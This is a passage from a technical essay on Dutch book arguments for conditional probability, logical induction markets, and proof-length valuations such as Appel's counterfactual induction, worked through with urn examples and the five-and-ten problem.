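so the less likely the condition, the more shares the bookie has to trade to make the same profit.

Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz use a different book, which takes place in two stages. The agent again prices "if the ball is not white, it is green" at 0.875. Before the draw, the bookie buys a share in "white" from her for 0.50 and sells her ten conditional shares. If the ball turns out not to be white, he also sells her ten shares in "red" before anyone checks the colour. She prices these at 0.20 each, because she updates on what she has learned by the ratio formula. Her gains and losses are:

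| Ball | Share in "white" | Ten conditional shares | Ten shares in "red" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.50 | refunded | not offered | −0.50 |
| Green | +0.50 | +1.25 | −2.00 | −0.25 |
| Red | +0.50 | −8.75 | +8.00 | −0.25 |

In the general version, the bookie sells N conditional shares, with N large enough to outweigh what he loses on ¬A when A is true. If A is false, the agent loses exactly P(A), so Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz assume that P(A) is positive. If P(A) were 0, the agent would sell the share in ¬A for 1, pay back 1 when A is false, and lose nothing.

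Their title refers to a proof by Lewis that the probability of a conditional can't generally be the ratio. He split the probability of "if A, then C" into the cases where C is true and where it is false, and took the conditional to have probability 1 when C is true and 0 when C is false. For the urn, this gives 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.4, the probability of green, instead of 0.8.

Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz reply that a white ball doesn't refute the conditional, even though it isn't green. In their model, one keeps drawing from the same urn until a ball comes out that isn't white, and the conditional is true if that ball is green. If the first ball isn't green, it is white with probability 5/6, and the conditional then still has probability 4/5. So the conditional's probability when the first ball isn't green is 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3 instead of 0, and its total probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8. The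 model also illustrates a refuted condition well, because the drawing never ends if every ball in the urn is white.

### Other ways to settle a conditional

The refund is only one possible settlement rule. Zhang (2024), in *On the Dutch Book Method for Conditionals*, lets the rule vary and uses the hull theorem to work out which prices are safe. If a bet on "if A, then B" refunds its price whenever A is false, safe prices satisfy the product equation above, but other rules make different prices safe.

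In an example adapted from Zhang, one urn contains 8 red and 2 blue balls, all without spots. Another contains 2 red and 8 blue balls, all with spots. A fair coin decides which urn Stefan draws from. How probable is it that if his ball is red, it has no spots? Eight of the ten red balls have no spots, so the ratio formula gives 0.8. But one could also reason that Stefan has an even chance of drawing from the urn where a red ball would have no spots, which gives 0.5.

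Both prices can be safe. With a plain refund, the bettor gets back 0.8 if the ball is blue. Under the rule that supports 0.5, a bet on a blue ball's draw instead pays what the conditional is worth in the urn the ball came from, which is 1 for the spotless urn and 0 for the spotted one. This rule works like imaging, since the payout depends on what would hold for a red ball from the same urn.

Compound sentences allow more disagreement. Someone rolls a fair die. Consider "either it landed on 2 if it landed on a prime, or it landed on 1 if it didn't". Zhang gives three candidate probabilities and the payoffs that support them:

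| Probability | Pays on a 1 or 2 | Pays on a 3, 4, 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5/9 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, if the roll is 3, the part about primes is false and the other part's condition isn't met, so the bet pays the other part's price of 1/3. The only even prime is 2, and the only odd roll that isn't prime is 1. The argument for a probability of 1 is that learning whether the roll was even or odd would make one certain of the sentence either way. Zhang concludes that different notions of a Dutch book support different, possibly incompatible, probabilities for conditionals.

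A bet's value can also depend on how people find out whether its condition is true. *HUTDAA 3* argues that the usual conditional probability fails to protect a gambler when a conditional bet goes ahead only if the parties receive agreed evidence that the condition holds. Suppose the evidence arrives for all 20 red balls in the original urn but only 40 of the 80 green ones. Then 40 of the 60 balls for which the bet goes ahead are green, and the safe price for "green" is 2/3 instead of 0.8. Mathematical conditions are often like this, because people can settle the bet only if somebody finds a proof.

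Two-stage books need an extra assumption when the later bet is on a conditional. McNamara and Zhang consider someone with credence 1/2 that a die landed even and 1/3 that if it landed on 1, 2 or 3, it landed on 2. When she learns that it landed even, she becomes certain of the conditional, although the ratio formula allows at most 2/3. On the usual argument, a bookie can exploit her. McNamara and Zhang reply that this argument assumes her plan to bet later is equivalent to a pair of bets now. If she is already certain she would win the later bet, they argue, she can reasonably deny that equivalence. Their reply doesn't affect the book about the coloured balls, because the later bet there is on "red", which is not a conditional.

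### When the bookie always refunds the money

Suppose the program's values under A are prices for conditional shares: 0.30 for an old bill, 0.30 for a new one and 0.40 for a bill of either kind. It has not yet worked out which bill it takes, and its credence in A is ε. A bookie sells the program one conditional share in "old" and one in "new", and buys one in "old or new" from it. If the program takes the 10, it loses 0.20 on these trades. Otherwise, the trades are refunded. The bookie makes the loss certain by also buying 0.2 shares in ¬A from the program at its price of 1 − ε per share. The program then loses 0.2ε whichever bill it takes.

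So V_A has to be additive as long as the program gives A any credence. But once the program has refuted A, ε = 0 and the loss is 0. Its prices of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 are then safe, and so are any others, because the equation q · P(A) = P(A ∧ B) becomes 0 = 0. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to learn V_A from conditional prices, including those in logical induction, because the constraint disappears just when the supposition becomes a logical counterfactual.

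Zhang's rule for the two urns still applies in a limited way. Suppose the program is unsure whether the bill on the table is old or new, and a bet on A pays whatever its price is in the actual case. Even after the refutation, the program's price for "I get 10 dollars" under A must be the average of its prices in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. But the prices within each case can still be anything.

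De Finetti's followers use a stronger standard and judge a set of conditional bets only by the cases where at least one of them goes ahead. This works well for the sphere. The point could land on the equator, so prices conditional on its landing there must be additive, even though the probability of that is 0. If the condition is a contradiction, no bet can go ahead. Pfeifer says it makes no sense to bet on such a condition, and this approach leaves the value undefined.

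"The program takes the 10" is true in some rows of a truth table but in no row that agrees with arithmetic. If all the rows count as cases, the program loses 0.20 in every case where the bets go ahead, so the standard requires its prices to be additive. If only the cases that agree with arithmetic count, the bets never go ahead and the standard doesn't apply. Either way, nobody will collect the 0.20, because the program takes the 5 and the bookie returns the money.

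## What do the traders of logical induction enforce?

To exploit an agent's prices, a bookie must first find flaws in them. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) gave this job to computer programs that trade every day at whatever prices the agent posts. Roughly, the agent's prices for unproved mathematical sentences meet the paper's standard if no fast program can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

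### How the market works

- *Prices.* On each day n, a program called the market posts a price $P_n(\varphi)$ from 0 to 1 for every sentence φ, and it buys and sells shares at that price.
- *Theorem prover.* By day n, a slow program has published a finite list $D_n$ of theorems. The list only grows. It might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- *Traders.* A trader is a program that places orders each day. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
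- *Worlds.* A world makes every sentence true or false. It is *plausible* on day n if it is propositionally consistent with $D_n$, which means that it obeys the truth tables and makes every theorem in $D_n$ true.

A world that contradicts arithmetic may stay plausible for a long time. For example, a world where the program takes the 10 stays plausible until the theorem prover has published enough of the calculation to exclude it. The plausible worlds are much like Hacking's list of personally possible worlds, except that the theorem prover's output determines when one is removed.

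A trader can see today's prices before it orders, but the size of its order must vary continuously with them. Without this rule, there might be no prices for the market to post. Suppose a sentence χ means "the price of χ today is below 0.50". A trader could buy χ whenever it costs less than 0.50 and sell it otherwise, so it would trade at every price. A continuous order that changes from buying to selling must be zero at some price, and the market can post that price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market can meet their standard by combining more and more traders into one giant trader and finding prices that leave it with almost nothing to gain.

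### What counts as exploitation

Suppose a share in φ costs 0.30 and a share in ¬φ costs 0.50. A trader buys one of each for 0.80.

| Plausible world | Share in φ | Share in ¬φ | Cash | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ is true | 1 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| φ is false | 0 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.20 |

The trader has a profit of 0.20 in every plausible world on the day it buys. It can make this trade without interpreting φ or waiting for a proof, and the profit counts even if arithmetic can never decide φ.

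A gain of 0.20 is not yet exploitation. To define that, collect the trader's net worth on every day, in every world that is plausible on that day:

$$\{\,W(\text{holdings after day } n) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\}.$$

The trader *exploits* the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

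If the two prices stay at 0.30 and 0.50, the trader can repeat its purchase every day. After n days it has gained 0.20n in every plausible world without ever being at a loss, so it exploits the market. To respond continuously to changing prices, it can buy $\delta_n = 1 - P_n(\varphi) - P_n(\neg\varphi)$ shares of each sentence on day n, or sell if this is negative. It then gains $\delta_n^2$ that day, which is 0.04 at the prices above. In a logical inductor the total of these gains must be finite, so $\delta_n$ must approach zero. The two prices could add up to 0.80 on a million days, but not on infinitely many.

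### Why the limiting prices are additive

We can treat the program's values for the bills as ordinary prices, with no supposition: 0.30 for an old one, 0.30 for a new one and 0.40 for either. A trader who sells the first two shares and buys the third makes 0.20, or loses 0.80 if the bill is both old and new. This trade is a gamble until the theorem prover rules out such a bill. After that, the profit is certain, and the trader can collect it every day until the prices change.

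Garrabrant and colleagues use trades like this to prove that the prices become coherent in the limit. They first show that the price of each sentence settles down. If a price kept swinging from below 0.40 to above 0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 0.20 on every swing, with no more than one share at risk. So each sentence has a limiting price $P_\infty(\varphi)$, and for a consistent theory Γ these prices satisfy:

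- $P_\infty(\varphi) = 1$ if Γ proves φ.
- $P_\infty(\varphi) = 0$ if Γ refutes φ.
- $P_\infty(\varphi \vee \psi) = P_\infty(\varphi) + P_\infty(\psi)$ if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

The limiting prices are therefore a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ, by a 1964 result of Gaifman's. In their shorter 2017 account, Garrabrant and colleagues compare the proof to a standard Dutch book argument put in terms of traders.

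As with an ordinary Dutch book, additivity comes from the settlement rule. The trader who paid 0.80 for φ and ¬φ together profited because exactly one of them is true in every plausible world. If we add worlds where both are true and worlds where neither is, the trader no longer exploits the market, because in a world where neither is true it loses 0.80 a day without limit.

No cleverer trader could do better with these two sentences. The prices 0.30 and 0.50 are averages over the four possible worlds, with weight 0.15 on "both", 0.15 on "only φ", 0.35 on "only ¬φ" and 0.35 on "neither". At constant prices, a trader's average net worth under these weights is always zero, so a trader that never loses more than 1 dollar in any world can't gain more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67 dollars, in any world, however much time and computing power it has. Alex Appel's proof-length valuations come from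 changing the settlement rule and leaving the traders much the same.

### Prices on a particular day

The criterion allows prices to be badly wrong on individual days. If we take a logical inductor and set every price to 0 on day 23, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in one day. Early prices can also have less severe errors. On day 17, for example, φ ∧ ψ might cost 0.12 while ψ costs 0.01, even though φ ∧ ψ entails ψ.

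The traders also make the prices of related sentences fit together before those sentences are proved or disproved. Suppose a computer program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no proof covers all the inputs. For each n, consider the prices on day n of the three sentences that state the possible outputs on input n. Their sum approaches 1 as n increases, even if the theorem prover needs far longer than n days to find each output. If the sum were too high infinitely often, a trader could sell a share in each of the three sentences, wait for the prover to confirm that only one pays, and start again. The same holds for any linear relation between sentences that an efficient program can list. For instance, if exactly three of every seven sentences are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3 before anyone knows which three are true.

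This is roughly what one would want from a bookie with the same resources as the agent, but the convergence has no deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues say that no program can calculate how long it takes, and they don't intend their algorithm for practical use.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no algorithm could post coherent prices every day. No computable function can both give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and be additive whenever arithmetic proves that two sentences exclude each other.

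If there were one, a program could use it to go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding either each sentence or its negation to a list so that the whole list always has a positive probability. At least one of the two options always works, because their probabilities add up to the list's current probability. The program can find one that works by calculating both probabilities to more and more decimal places until one is clearly positive. The finished list would decide every sentence, and it would never contradict arithmetic, since a list that did would have probability 0. But Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list.

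A logical inductor's prices are computable each day, so they break one of these two conditions every day, even when nobody has tampered with them. Only the limiting prices can satisfy both. Mercier and colleagues also construct functions that satisfy both conditions and that a program can approximate, with outputs that converge to the right values. They find this unsatisfying because no one can tell at any stage how far the current output is from the right value.

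No program can combine additivity with certainty in every theorem, but the result is not evidence against additivity in particular. A program could treat every unanalysed sentence as an independent fair coin, and its prices would obey the truth-table version of all three axioms, though it would price the theorem "31 × 47 = 1,457" at 0.50.

*Gaifman's condition* requires the value of "some number has property F" to be the limit of the values of "one of the numbers up to n has property F" as n grows. Mercier and colleagues show that, together with their other two conditions, this forces every arithmetical truth to have value 1 and every falsehood to have value 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define such a function, so no program can compute one either. A logical inductor avoids this problem by violating Gaifman's condition. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the limiting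 price of "one of the first n proofs leads to a contradiction" is 0 for every n, but the limiting price of "some proof leads to a contradiction" is positive, because Peano arithmetic can't refute that sentence.

### Slower traders can still win

The criterion must be limited to efficiently computable traders, because every computable market loses to some computable trader. For each n, let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.50". A program slower than the market could run the market's own code to compute this price in advance, and so determine whether χₙ is true. It buys a share if the price is below 0.50 and sells one otherwise, then waits for the theorem prover to confirm the result before trading again. It makes at least 0.50 on each trade and never risks more than 0.50.

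*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) describes a similar standoff for ordinary asset prices, with proofs it presents as expository restatements of familiar ideas. For every computable trader that states its positions exactly, there is a computable sequence of prices on which it never makes a profit. To generate the prices, one runs the trader's code, lowering the price whenever the trader holds the asset and raising it whenever the trader has sold the asset short. If the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% a day, a trader that holds one share on the first day and shorts one on the second loses 10 and then 9. Conversely, a trader that has the program generating the prices can profit at every step, provided the price moves every day.

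Svozil's traders can profit only from changes in price, whereas a trader in logical induction can hold its shares until the prover settles them, so the results don't carry over directly. But in both settings, it matters a great deal which side has enough computing power to run the other's code. Whether a market is exploitable depends on the class of traders it faces, just as the fairness of a Dutch book depended on what the bookie knew.

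### Conditional prices

Garrabrant and colleagues want a good reasoner to give sensible answers about impossible suppositions. A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false might say that some elliptic curves would not be modular, rather than that everything would follow. Garrabrant and colleagues call logical inductors' performance on this "interesting but unclear".

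The obvious way to get values under a supposition ψ is to use conditional prices, which they define as follows:

$$P_n(\varphi \mid \psi) = \begin{cases} P_n(\varphi \wedge \psi)\,/\,P_n(\psi) & \text{if } P_n(\varphi \wedge \psi) < P_n(\psi), \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the ratio formula capped at 1. On day 17 in the example above, the uncapped ratio would be 0.12/0.01, or 12. The second line also applies when ψ has price 0, so every sentence then has conditional price 1.

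Their theorem about conditioning covers any computable logical inductor over a consistent theory Γ whose axioms a program can list. For any sentence ψ, the inductor's conditional prices given ψ are a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom. One can also add a new supposition every day, provided that an efficient program can list the suppositions. For instance, one could start with a market whose theory contains no axioms of arithmetic and condition it on those axioms one at a time.

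The theorem doesn't require ψ to be consistent with Γ, but for logical counterfactuals, where Γ refutes ψ, it places no constraint on prices. After some day, no world obeys the truth tables and makes both ψ and all the published theorems true. With no worlds left in which to value a trader's holdings, the set of its possible net worths stops growing and has an upper bound, so no trader can exploit any prices. The prices 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 for the bills, repeated every day, would count as a logical inductor over this inconsistent theory, and so would prices chosen at random.

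The theorem is nontrivial when ψ is consistent with Γ. Its proof turns any trader that exploits the conditional prices into one that exploits the ordinary prices. Whenever the original trader buys a share in φ, the new one makes de Finetti's conditional bet on φ given ψ by buying a share in φ ∧ ψ and selling $P_n(\varphi \wedge \psi)/P_n(\psi)$ shares in ψ.

The proof requires the price of ψ to stay above some positive number on all but finitely many days. It does, because otherwise a trader with 1 dollar could exploit the market by buying one share when ψ costs less than 1/2, another when it costs less than 1/4, another when it costs less than 1/8, and so on. The trader would collect unlimited shares for less than a dollar, and since Γ never refutes ψ, there would always be a plausible world where all of them pay.

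Some false suppositions pass this test. "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is presumably false, but Peano arithmetic can't refute it. Its price stays positive, and the limiting prices conditional on it obey the probability axioms. A false claim about which bill a program takes fails the test, because anyone can refute it by running the program.

### Refuted and very improbable suppositions

Let A be "the program takes the 10", and suppose the theorem prover has refuted it. If a share of A still cost one millionth of a dollar every day, a trader could sell a million shares and make a dollar a day with no risk. If the price halved every day, the trader could still make a dollar a day by doubling its order every day. The price of A therefore has to fall faster than traders can enlarge their orders, and so do the prices of "A and the bill is old" and "A and the bill is new". All of these shares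 are worthless, so no trader gains by correcting the ratios between their prices.

A supposition may also be improbable but not yet refuted. Suppose the program faces the two bills every day, and let Aₙ be "the program takes the 10 on day n". The program usually takes the 5, and traders betting on this pattern keep the price of Aₙ at only 0.001.

Additivity can hold even at prices this low. Suppose that "Aₙ and old" and "Aₙ and new" cost 0.0003 each, while "Aₙ and either" costs 0.0004. If "old" just means "not new", the truth tables already rule out a bill that is both. A trader that sells the first two and buys the third makes only 0.0002 per set but takes no risk, so it can trade 5,000 sets and make a dollar. Traders can keep conditional prices close to additive this way, as long as the price of Aₙ doesn't fall faster than they can enlarge their orders.

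The traders have much less control over which additive values the market ends up with. Suppose "Aₙ and the program gets nothing" costs 0.0001, so the conditional price of getting nothing is 0.1. A trader who bids the share up to 0.0009 raises the conditional price to 0.9 and pays less than a tenth of a cent per share. Someone who disagrees can sell at 0.0009, but would lose almost a dollar per share if the program took the 10 and got nothing. A seller who can't afford to lose more than a dollar can have only one share outstanding at a time, and needs more than 1,100 successful trades to earn a dollar.

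The distortion can also last. If the price of Aₙ falls like 1/n², buying one such share every day forever costs less than 2 dollars in total. The program calculates that taking the 10 will probably get it nothing, so it takes the 5, and nobody ever proves the buyer wrong about the 10. The spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem sustained itself in much the same way.

### Trying the other action now and then

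One remedy is to have the program explore by occasionally taking a random bill. Suppose a trader thinks the 10-dollar bill pays 10 dollars, but the conditional price of this is 0.10. The trader buys a conditional share every day. On most days it gets its money back, but each time the program takes the 10, the trader makes 0.90. If the program takes the 10 infinitely often, these profits are unlimited, so the conditional price has to rise. The program then learns that the 10 is the better bill and starts taking it, except when it occasionally explores by taking the 5.

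The program can explore less often over time, as long as the rate doesn't fall too quickly. If it tries the other bill with probability 1/n on day n, the expected number of experiments is about 7.5 after a thousand days and 14.4 after a million, and it grows without limit. With probability 1/n², the expected number over all time is only about 1.6, so the traders may never get enough evidence.

The experiments also have to be unpredictable. If traders could tell which days the experiments fall on, the price of Aₙ would be close to zero on the other days, and the conditional prices on those days would be as unreliable as before. If the program uses a physical coin, Aₙ is an ordinary contingent claim, not a logical counterfactual. The program can instead use something like remote digits of π, which are fixed but too hard for the traders to calculate in time. Then Aₙ is logically false on most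 days, but the traders don't know which ones until later.

Even with good exploration, the conditional prices only describe what happens when the program experiments. A lever might shock only people who pull it as an experiment. Someone who never pulls it for any other reason will conclude that it always gives a shock. The agent that went right only when a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits made a similar mistake, and the Troll Bridge problem depends on another. Exploration is also a bad idea if an action could destroy the program, because it may not survive to use what it learns.

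### Giving the traders an action as input

Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposes a variant that doesn't divide by the price of an action ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor). Instead of trading on sentences about which action the agent takes, the traders receive a possible action as an input. On day n:

1. For each available action a, every trader says what it would buy and sell if the agent took a.
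2. The market uses the orders for a to set a separate list of prices, $\hat{P}_n[a]$.
3. The agent calculates its expected utility for each action,

$$\hat{E}_n[a](U_n) = \sum_{\sigma} \hat{P}_n[a](\sigma)\, U_n(\sigma),$$

where σ ranges over the strings of n bits that describe how things might turn out, and takes the action with the highest result.

4. When the market later works out how well each trader has done, it counts only the orders for the action the agent actually took.

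The program now has values for taking the 10 even after it has proved that it won't, with no 0/0. These values are additive, but only because Benson-Tilsen requires $\hat{P}_n[a]$ to be a probability distribution over worlds. The scheme therefore shows what additive values for logical counterfactuals could look like, but it gives no argument that the values have to be additive.

It also doesn't make them accurate. Two traders could place identical, sensible orders when the input is "take the 5" but disagree when it is "take the 10", with one betting that the program gets 10 dollars and the other that it gets nothing. As long as the program takes the 5, their records are the same, and the market has no basis for giving one more weight than the other. If the second trader starts with more influence, the program keeps taking the 5. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a natural baseline but says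 it "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals". Taking the 10 once in a while would show which trader is right, but it would bring back the drawbacks of exploration.

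## Can a market on impossible suppositions be forced away from probabilities?

In Benson-Tilsen's market, bets on the 10 never pay out. In 2019, Alex Appel proposed *counterfactual induction*, a market where they do. A share's payout depends on proofs. A share in a sentence is worth little if adding that sentence to an impossible supposition makes a contradiction much easier to derive.

As in Benson-Tilsen's scheme, each supposition has its own list of prices. Appel thinks people reason this way too. Someone who wonders how a timber shortage in Estonia would affect the price of pencils imagines the shortage and asks what pencils would cost, rather than estimating the probability of the shortage and dividing by it.

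### An earlier formula

Decision theorists had already tried to infer counterfactuals from the lengths of proofs. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that B is a genuine counterfactual consequence of A if "if A, then B" has a much shorter proof than "if A, then not B". Sam Eisenstat refuted this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, with an example in which the shorter proof leads to a payoff of 0 and the right answer is 10.

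*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to rescue the idea with a formula. Let the axioms include the supposition, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from them. The value of φ is then

$$\nu(\varphi) = \frac{d(\neg\varphi)}{d(\varphi) + d(\neg\varphi)}.$$

Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so both lengths are finite. If "the agent gets 10" has a 100-symbol proof and its negation has a 900-symbol proof, "the agent gets 10" has value 0.9. The formula handles Eisenstat's example if one adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic to the axioms. The proof of "the agent gets 10" then becomes short, while the proof of "the agent gets 0" has to use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

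Under this formula, the values of a sentence and its negation always sum to 1, but additivity can fail. Suppose the shortest contradiction takes 600 symbols, φ has a 300-symbol proof, θ has a 200-symbol proof, and φ ∧ θ has a 500-symbol proof. Suppose also that proving the negation of any of these sentences requires deriving the contradiction first. Then φ is worth 600/900, or 0.67, φ ∧ θ is worth 600/1,100, or 0.55, and φ ∧ ¬θ is worth at least 200/800, or 0.25. Additivity requires the last two values to sum to the value of φ, but they sum to at least 0.79.

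### Appel's definition and its repairs

Appel starts from the length of a contradiction instead. A supposition A is now a finite set of sentences, so it can contain axioms of arithmetic and the program's code as well as "the program takes the 10". Let ℓ(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from A and φ together, and let ℓ(A) be the length of the shortest one from A alone. The first definition is

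$$V_A(\varphi) = \frac{\ell(\varphi)}{\ell(A)}.$$

Suppose it takes 1,000 symbols to trace the code and refute A. Adding "the program gets 0 dollars" allows a much shorter refutation, because the universe pays whatever bill the program takes. If this refutation takes 20 symbols, "the program gets 0 dollars" is worth 20/1,000, or 0.02. Adding "the program gets 10 dollars" doesn't help to refute A, so that sentence is worth 1. The spurious proof that taking the 10 yields nothing does no harm here, because its first step is to show that the program doesn't take the 10, which takes 1,000 symbols.

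When A is consistent, ℓ(A) is infinite, so any sentence that A refutes is worth 0. But if A doesn't refute the sentence, the ratio is infinity over infinity.

A worse problem is that a sentence unrelated to A doesn't shorten the contradiction, and neither does its negation, so both are worth 1. This would stop traders from steadying the market. Traders in Appel's scheme only bet against sentences. A trader who bets against φ receives its price and later pays its value, for a gain of

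$$P_A(\varphi) - V_A(\varphi).$$

Suppose the price of φ is 0.60 on Monday and 0.40 on Tuesday, and the prices of φ and ¬φ sum to 1. A trader can sell φ on Monday and ¬φ on Tuesday for 0.60 each. If the values of φ and ¬φ sum to 1, the trader gains 0.20. If both are worth 1, the trader loses 0.80, and prices can keep swinging without anyone profiting from it.

Appel therefore treats the ratio as an upper bound on the value, and separately requires that $V_A(\varphi) + V_A(\neg\varphi) = 1$. (Letting buying and selling prices differ would be another way out.) The two bounds then have to sum to at least 1. This is nearly guaranteed, because a refutation of φ and a refutation of ¬φ together refute A by cases. If they take 300 and 500 symbols, A has a refutation of about 800. But joining them takes a few symbols too. If it takes 50, and there is no shorter refutation of A, the bounds are 300/850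 and 500/850, which sum to only 0.94. Appel solves this by counting the joining as free:

$$\ell(\varphi \vee \psi) \le \ell(\varphi) + \ell(\psi).$$

Two more repairs concern sentences that are equivalent by truth tables alone, but so long that proving the equivalence takes more symbols than refuting A. Suppose φ and ψ are two such sentences. Proof lengths then allow φ and ¬ψ to be worth 0.20 each. If the market gives equivalent sentences the same price, the prices of φ and ¬ψ sum to 1, and a trader who bets against both gains 0.60. So Appel requires equivalent sentences to have equal values as well as equal prices.

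This conflicts with the bounds. Suppose ψ is equivalent to ¬φ, but proving this takes 800 symbols, while φ and ψ can each be refuted in 100. The shortest refutation of A might then take 1,000 symbols, so the bounds on φ and ψ are 0.1 each, but their values have to sum to 1. Appel solves this by changing the denominator to the length of the shortest refutation of A with the help of any sentence that follows from A by truth tables alone. One such sentence is φ ∨ ψ, and with its help the refutation takes 200 symbols. The bounds are now 0.5 each, which is just enough for the values to sum to 1.

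Appel ends up with five conditions, where "given A" means that one looks only at the rows of the truth table where every sentence in A is true:

1. *Proof-length bound.* $V_A(\varphi) \le \ell(\varphi)/\ell^*$, where ℓ\* is the smallest ℓ(τ) for any sentence τ that is true in every row given A.
2. *Propositional equivalence.* If φ and ψ agree in every row given A, they have the same value.
3. *Excluded middle.* $V_A(\varphi) + V_A(\neg\varphi) = 1$.
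4. *Unitarity.* $V_A(A) = 1$.
5. *Subadditivity.* $V_A(\varphi \vee \psi) \le V_A(\varphi) + V_A(\psi)$.

The last condition reflects proof by cases, since a refutation of φ and a refutation of ψ can be combined into a refutation of φ ∨ ψ.

The conditions can only be met if the supposition A is propositionally consistent. If A is a contradiction, such as "it is raining and it is not raining", no row makes it true, so A and ¬A trivially agree in every row where A is true. Conditions 2 and 4 then give both sentences the value 1 given A, which condition 3 forbids.

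### Is monotonicity missing?

Appel says that these conditions lack a crucial property, namely that a sentence is never worth more than anything it entails. Its absence seems natural if one thinks about proofs. A long, complicated sentence can entail a short one that may be easier to refute, because refuting the long one requires noticing the entailment first.

But conditions 2 to 5 already imply monotonicity, by an argument that isn't in Appel's posts. Suppose φ entails ψ by truth tables, given A. Then ψ ∨ ¬φ is true in every row given A, so it has the same value as A, which is 1. By subadditivity and excluded middle,

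$$1 = V_A(\psi \vee \neg\varphi) \le V_A(\psi) + V_A(\neg\varphi) = V_A(\psi) + 1 - V_A(\varphi),$$

and therefore $V_A(\varphi) \le V_A(\psi)$. So the long sentence is subject to the short one's bound as well as its own, however hard the entailment is to notice.

Monotonicity is also redundant in Baoding Liu's uncertainty theory, an alternative to probability whose "uncertain measures" resemble Appel's valuations without the proof-length bound. *Uncertainty measures* lists Liu's axioms as normality, monotonicity, self-duality (the excluded-middle condition for events) and countable subadditivity, and describes them as poorly justified. Liu has proved that monotonicity follows from the other three.

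If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ exclude each other given A, then $\varphi$ entails the negation of $\psi$, so $V_A(\varphi) \le 1 - V_A(\psi)$. The values of two mutually exclusive sentences therefore sum to at most 1, although the values of three or more can sum to more than 1.

### The counterexample

Appel's argument against probabilities uses four outcomes, exactly one of which happens given A. Let $V_A$ give 1/2 to every set of one, two or three outcomes, and 1 to the set of all four. The complement of any set with value 1/2 also has value 1/2, so excluded middle holds. Subadditivity holds because the values of any two such sets sum to 1 and their union has value at most 1. Appel assumes that the proof-length bound and propositional equivalence also hold.

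If a market's prices form a probability distribution, one share in each outcome costs 1 in total. Under $V_A$, each of the four shares pays 1/2, so someone who buys all four pays 1 and collects 2.

Appel describes the trade differently, as buying four shares of the form "one of these three outcomes will happen". Each outcome belongs to three of the four groups, so any probability distribution gives these shares a total price of 3. They pay 2, so a buyer would lose 1. Appel's calculation, which gives a gain of 1, is correct for a seller:

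| Trade at any probability distribution | Total price | Total payout | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the four single outcomes | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Buy the four groups of three | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Sell the four groups of three | 3 | 2 | +1 |

The confusion arises because *Counterfactual Induction (Algorithm Sketch, Fixpoint Proof)* uses shares that bet against a sentence when a trader buys them. By excluded middle, selling "one of the first three will happen" is the same as buying "the fourth will happen", so the first and last rows of the table describe the same trade.

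Three outcomes are enough to make probabilistic prices exploitable. The valuation from the beginning, which gave 1/2 to each of the payoffs $6, $7 and $8 and 1/2 to each pair, also satisfies excluded middle and subadditivity. Under any probability distribution, the prices of the three payoffs sum to 1, but they settle at a total of 1.50. With only two outcomes, each is equivalent to the negation of the other, so their values must sum to 1 and traders have no gap to exploit.

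If the bets instead pay in the ordinary way, an agent who prices each of four outcomes at 1/2 will pay 2 for all four shares and collect 1. So each price list leads to a sure loss of 1 when the other list's rule settles the bets. This fits the hull theorem, since the payoffs sum to 2 under one rule and to 1 under the other.

Appel's values also break the sum law. Let φ and ψ be two of the outcomes. They exclude each other given A, so φ ∧ ψ is worth 0, and

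$$V_A(\varphi) + V_A(\psi) = 1, \qquad V_A(\varphi \vee \psi) + V_A(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The logic of paradox therefore can't justify these values. An average of its worlds can give 1/2 to each of φ, ψ and φ ∨ ψ only if it also gives 1/2 to φ ∧ ψ. Dempster–Shafer belief functions can't justify them either, because they must give a disjunction of exclusive sentences at least the sum of the disjuncts' values.

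### How strongly does this force the market?

In the counterexample, a market that posts a probability distribution loses money if the bets settle at 1/2 each. But many valuations may satisfy the five conditions for the same supposition, and some of them may be additive. If the possible settlements include an additive valuation, a market that posts exactly those values can't suffer a sure loss.

The logical induction criterion is stricter, because a trader with limited losses can exploit the market by making unlimited gains under only some of the settlements. For example, a trader might pay a total of 1 each day for all four outcomes. By subadditivity and unitarity, the outcomes are always worth at least 1 in total, so the trader never loses. Under the valuation that gives them 1/2 each, it gains 1 every day. As long as this valuation remains on the list, the trader can exploit a market that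 posts a probability distribution every day.

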